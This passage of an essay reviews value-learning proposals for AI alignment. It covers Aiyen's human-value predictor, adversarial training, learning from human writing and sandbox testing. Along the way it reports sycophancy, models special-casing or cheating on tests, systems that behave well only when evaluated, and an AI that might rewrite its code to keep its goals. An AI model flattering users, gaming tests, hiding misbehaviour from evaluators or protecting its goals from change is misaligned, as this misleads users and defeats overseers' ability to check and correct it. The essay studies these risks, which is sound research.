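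The success of deep learning matters a great deal if the second reading is right. Neural networks have learned many vague human concepts from examples, and Hibbard and Aiyen both planned to use what a network learned as the AI's goal. If the network were accurate enough, an AI that maximised the network's output would be acting on human values. On the first reading, deep learning changes little, because an AI whose goals come from elsewhere could model human values very well and still not act on them.

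Aiyen's proposal has to overcome both difficulties. The learned concept must be accurate, and the AI must adopt it while people can still change its goals, before it becomes powerful and settles on other ones.

Yudkowsky also warned that an AI with other aims would have reason to predict what people approve of, so that it could act without their interference. A bribe or a convincing lie can win approval, so what people approve of isn't the same as what they value or would value on reflection. A predictor trained only to forecast whether people will approve of its actions could learn what wins approval instead of what people value, and still have a very low prediction loss.

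### What language models show

Language models can infer some of what people want. GPT-3 helped a planner match human judgements of which gem a team was trying to reach, and later models have learned to predict users' intentions. These results show that language models can use words as evidence of a goal. But the tasks had short-term goals and a known right answer, so they don't show whether a model can work out what someone values when their behaviour conflicts with it.

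Sycophancy is evidence that a model can misuse what it learns about a person. Ngo and colleagues report that language models trained on human feedback often match their answers to the user's stated views, whether or not those views are true. To do this, a model has to infer what the user believes and would like to hear. This is much easier than inferring her values from her behavior, because she has already stated her views.

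In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects to describing sycophancy as reward hacking. He guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of sycophancy. If so, a flattering model is doing what its training rewarded. A user who enjoys flattery but would be better off with honest criticism has two conflicting wishes, and a thumbs-up records only the wish for flattery.

Programming provides better examples of models that understand a task and still don't do it as intended. In a reply to Byrnes, another user quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally used "special-casing" to pass tests. A program that does this recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. A model that can write such a program could easily explain why nobody wants it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is similar evidence, since the tasks disallowed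 some of the strategies it used.

Neither case establishes goal misgeneralisation. Anthropic attributed the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. If so, training rewarded the behaviour, and better tests might remove it. If a model cheats in a way that training never rewarded, the cheating must come from how the model generalised, and fixing the tests may not help. To distinguish these two causes, researchers need the training records as well as the model's behaviour after training.

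Good behaviour by language models may also be weak evidence of how a predictor trained in games would behave. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects specification problems to become serious again with a future kind of AI that learns open-endedly by itself, because reinforcement learning's reward functions are written in code, not natural language. Aiyen's predictor would train on this kind of reward. It wouldn't start with a language model's knowledge of what people usually mean unless its designers supplied it.

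### More varied and adversarial agents

Aiyen's main answer to doubts about transfer was to train on a wider variety of agents, including adversarial ones, which are chosen because the predictor mispredicts them. For example, if a predictor has not been trained on agents whose wishes depend on their mood, adversarial training might find such agents and add them to the training set.

This should help with gaps that the simulation is able to represent, as it did when ToMnet trained on both erratic and nearly deterministic agents. But an adversary can only build agents from the goals and planners its designers give it, and more freedom isn't always better. Suppose it can build two agents that behave identically, one that wants apples and one that hates them. If the predictor gives probability $q$ to "wants apples", its log loss on the worse of the two is

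$$\max\big(-\ln q,\;-\ln(1-q)\big)$$

The worst-case loss is lowest at $q=0.5$, where it is 0.693 nats. Training against an unrestricted adversary would therefore train the predictor to ignore behaviour. To avoid this, designers have to rule out agents that walk towards what they hate, which is again a normative assumption.

Byrnes worried that designers wouldn't program the simulated characters well enough, and that an AI would learn strange lessons from them that didn't apply to people. He added that the proposal might still be a useful part of a solution. The experiments with human models in Minecraft support both views, because the choice of simulated human made a large difference to how well an assistant could help.

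### Human writing

Aiyen also thought that the predictor might learn from human writing. In novels, diaries and advice columns, people often explain why someone acted against her own wishes. Simulated agents don't supply this kind of judgement, which a predictor needs to interpret the smoker's behaviour.

One commenter argued that an AI might need relatively little of this material. A Go program has to learn only a short rule for winning and can acquire nearly all of its skill through self-play. Similarly, an AI might learn human values from "many many books" and its other abilities from much larger amounts of data. The analogy supports separating goals from skills, but the rule for winning in Go is exact, whereas writers contradict each other and their books aren't labeled with a true utility function.

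Byrnes suggests something similar with videos in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which he revised in January 2026. People would label the videos, and an AI would receive reward whenever it paid attention to a happy character, so that it came to want people to be happy. He concedes that this "sounds stupid" and doesn't know whether it would work. The reward would at least connect the label to what the AI wants, unlike the training of a predictor that only reads about values. But the AI could instead learn to want videos of happy characters.

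### Reproducing the target's network

A simulated target agent can be a neural network, so Aiyen proposed testing whether the predictor could output that network. A predictor that understood the connections and weights of many agents might eventually understand a human mind too. Aiyen acknowledged that a deceptive predictor might pass the test and that it would be hard to check against people.

The test would have to compare what the networks do rather than their individual weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. A single layer of 100 neurons can therefore be arranged in about $10^{158}$ equivalent ways, and the predictor could not infer from the agent's behaviour which arrangement its designers used.

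Even a perfect copy of a person's policy would not separate her values from her mistakes. A copy of her brain might contain more information, but someone would still have to know how to read her values from it. The test also can't show what the predictor will do with its knowledge, since an accurate model of a person is useful for defrauding her as well as for caring for her.

### Testing in a sandbox

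*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* makes a closely related proposal to turn alignment into a set of measurable tests in simulation that capture the essence of the real problem, and to improve AI designs safely through trial and error. Researchers could then check whether an AI had learned to value what others value before anyone released it.

Such tests can reveal many faults. If a predictor passes all of 1,000 independent tests, designers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than about 0.3 per cent of tests of that kind. This figure doesn't cover situations missing from the simulation, such as access to the register that holds the score.

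The tests also become less informative if a system can tell that it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards, though they were too simple to have intended any deception. When Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 questions about itself, such as its architecture and training, it answered 85 per cent correctly. They warn that penalising a capable system for the misbehaviour people catch may teach it which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

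In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes hopes that sandbox tests will provide some evidence of safety but doubts that they would be enough, even together with methods for examining a network's internal workings. He expects advanced AI to keep learning from the real world after release. He compares this to children who behave as their parents taught them while they live at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. An AI that had learned in simulation to serve others might likewise adopt whatever behaviour its reward function favoured in the real world.

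Byrnes allows that early training may still matter. A released AI might quickly take actions that nobody can reverse, or alter its own code to preserve its existing goals. In either case, what it learned from the simulated agents could have lasting effects on people.
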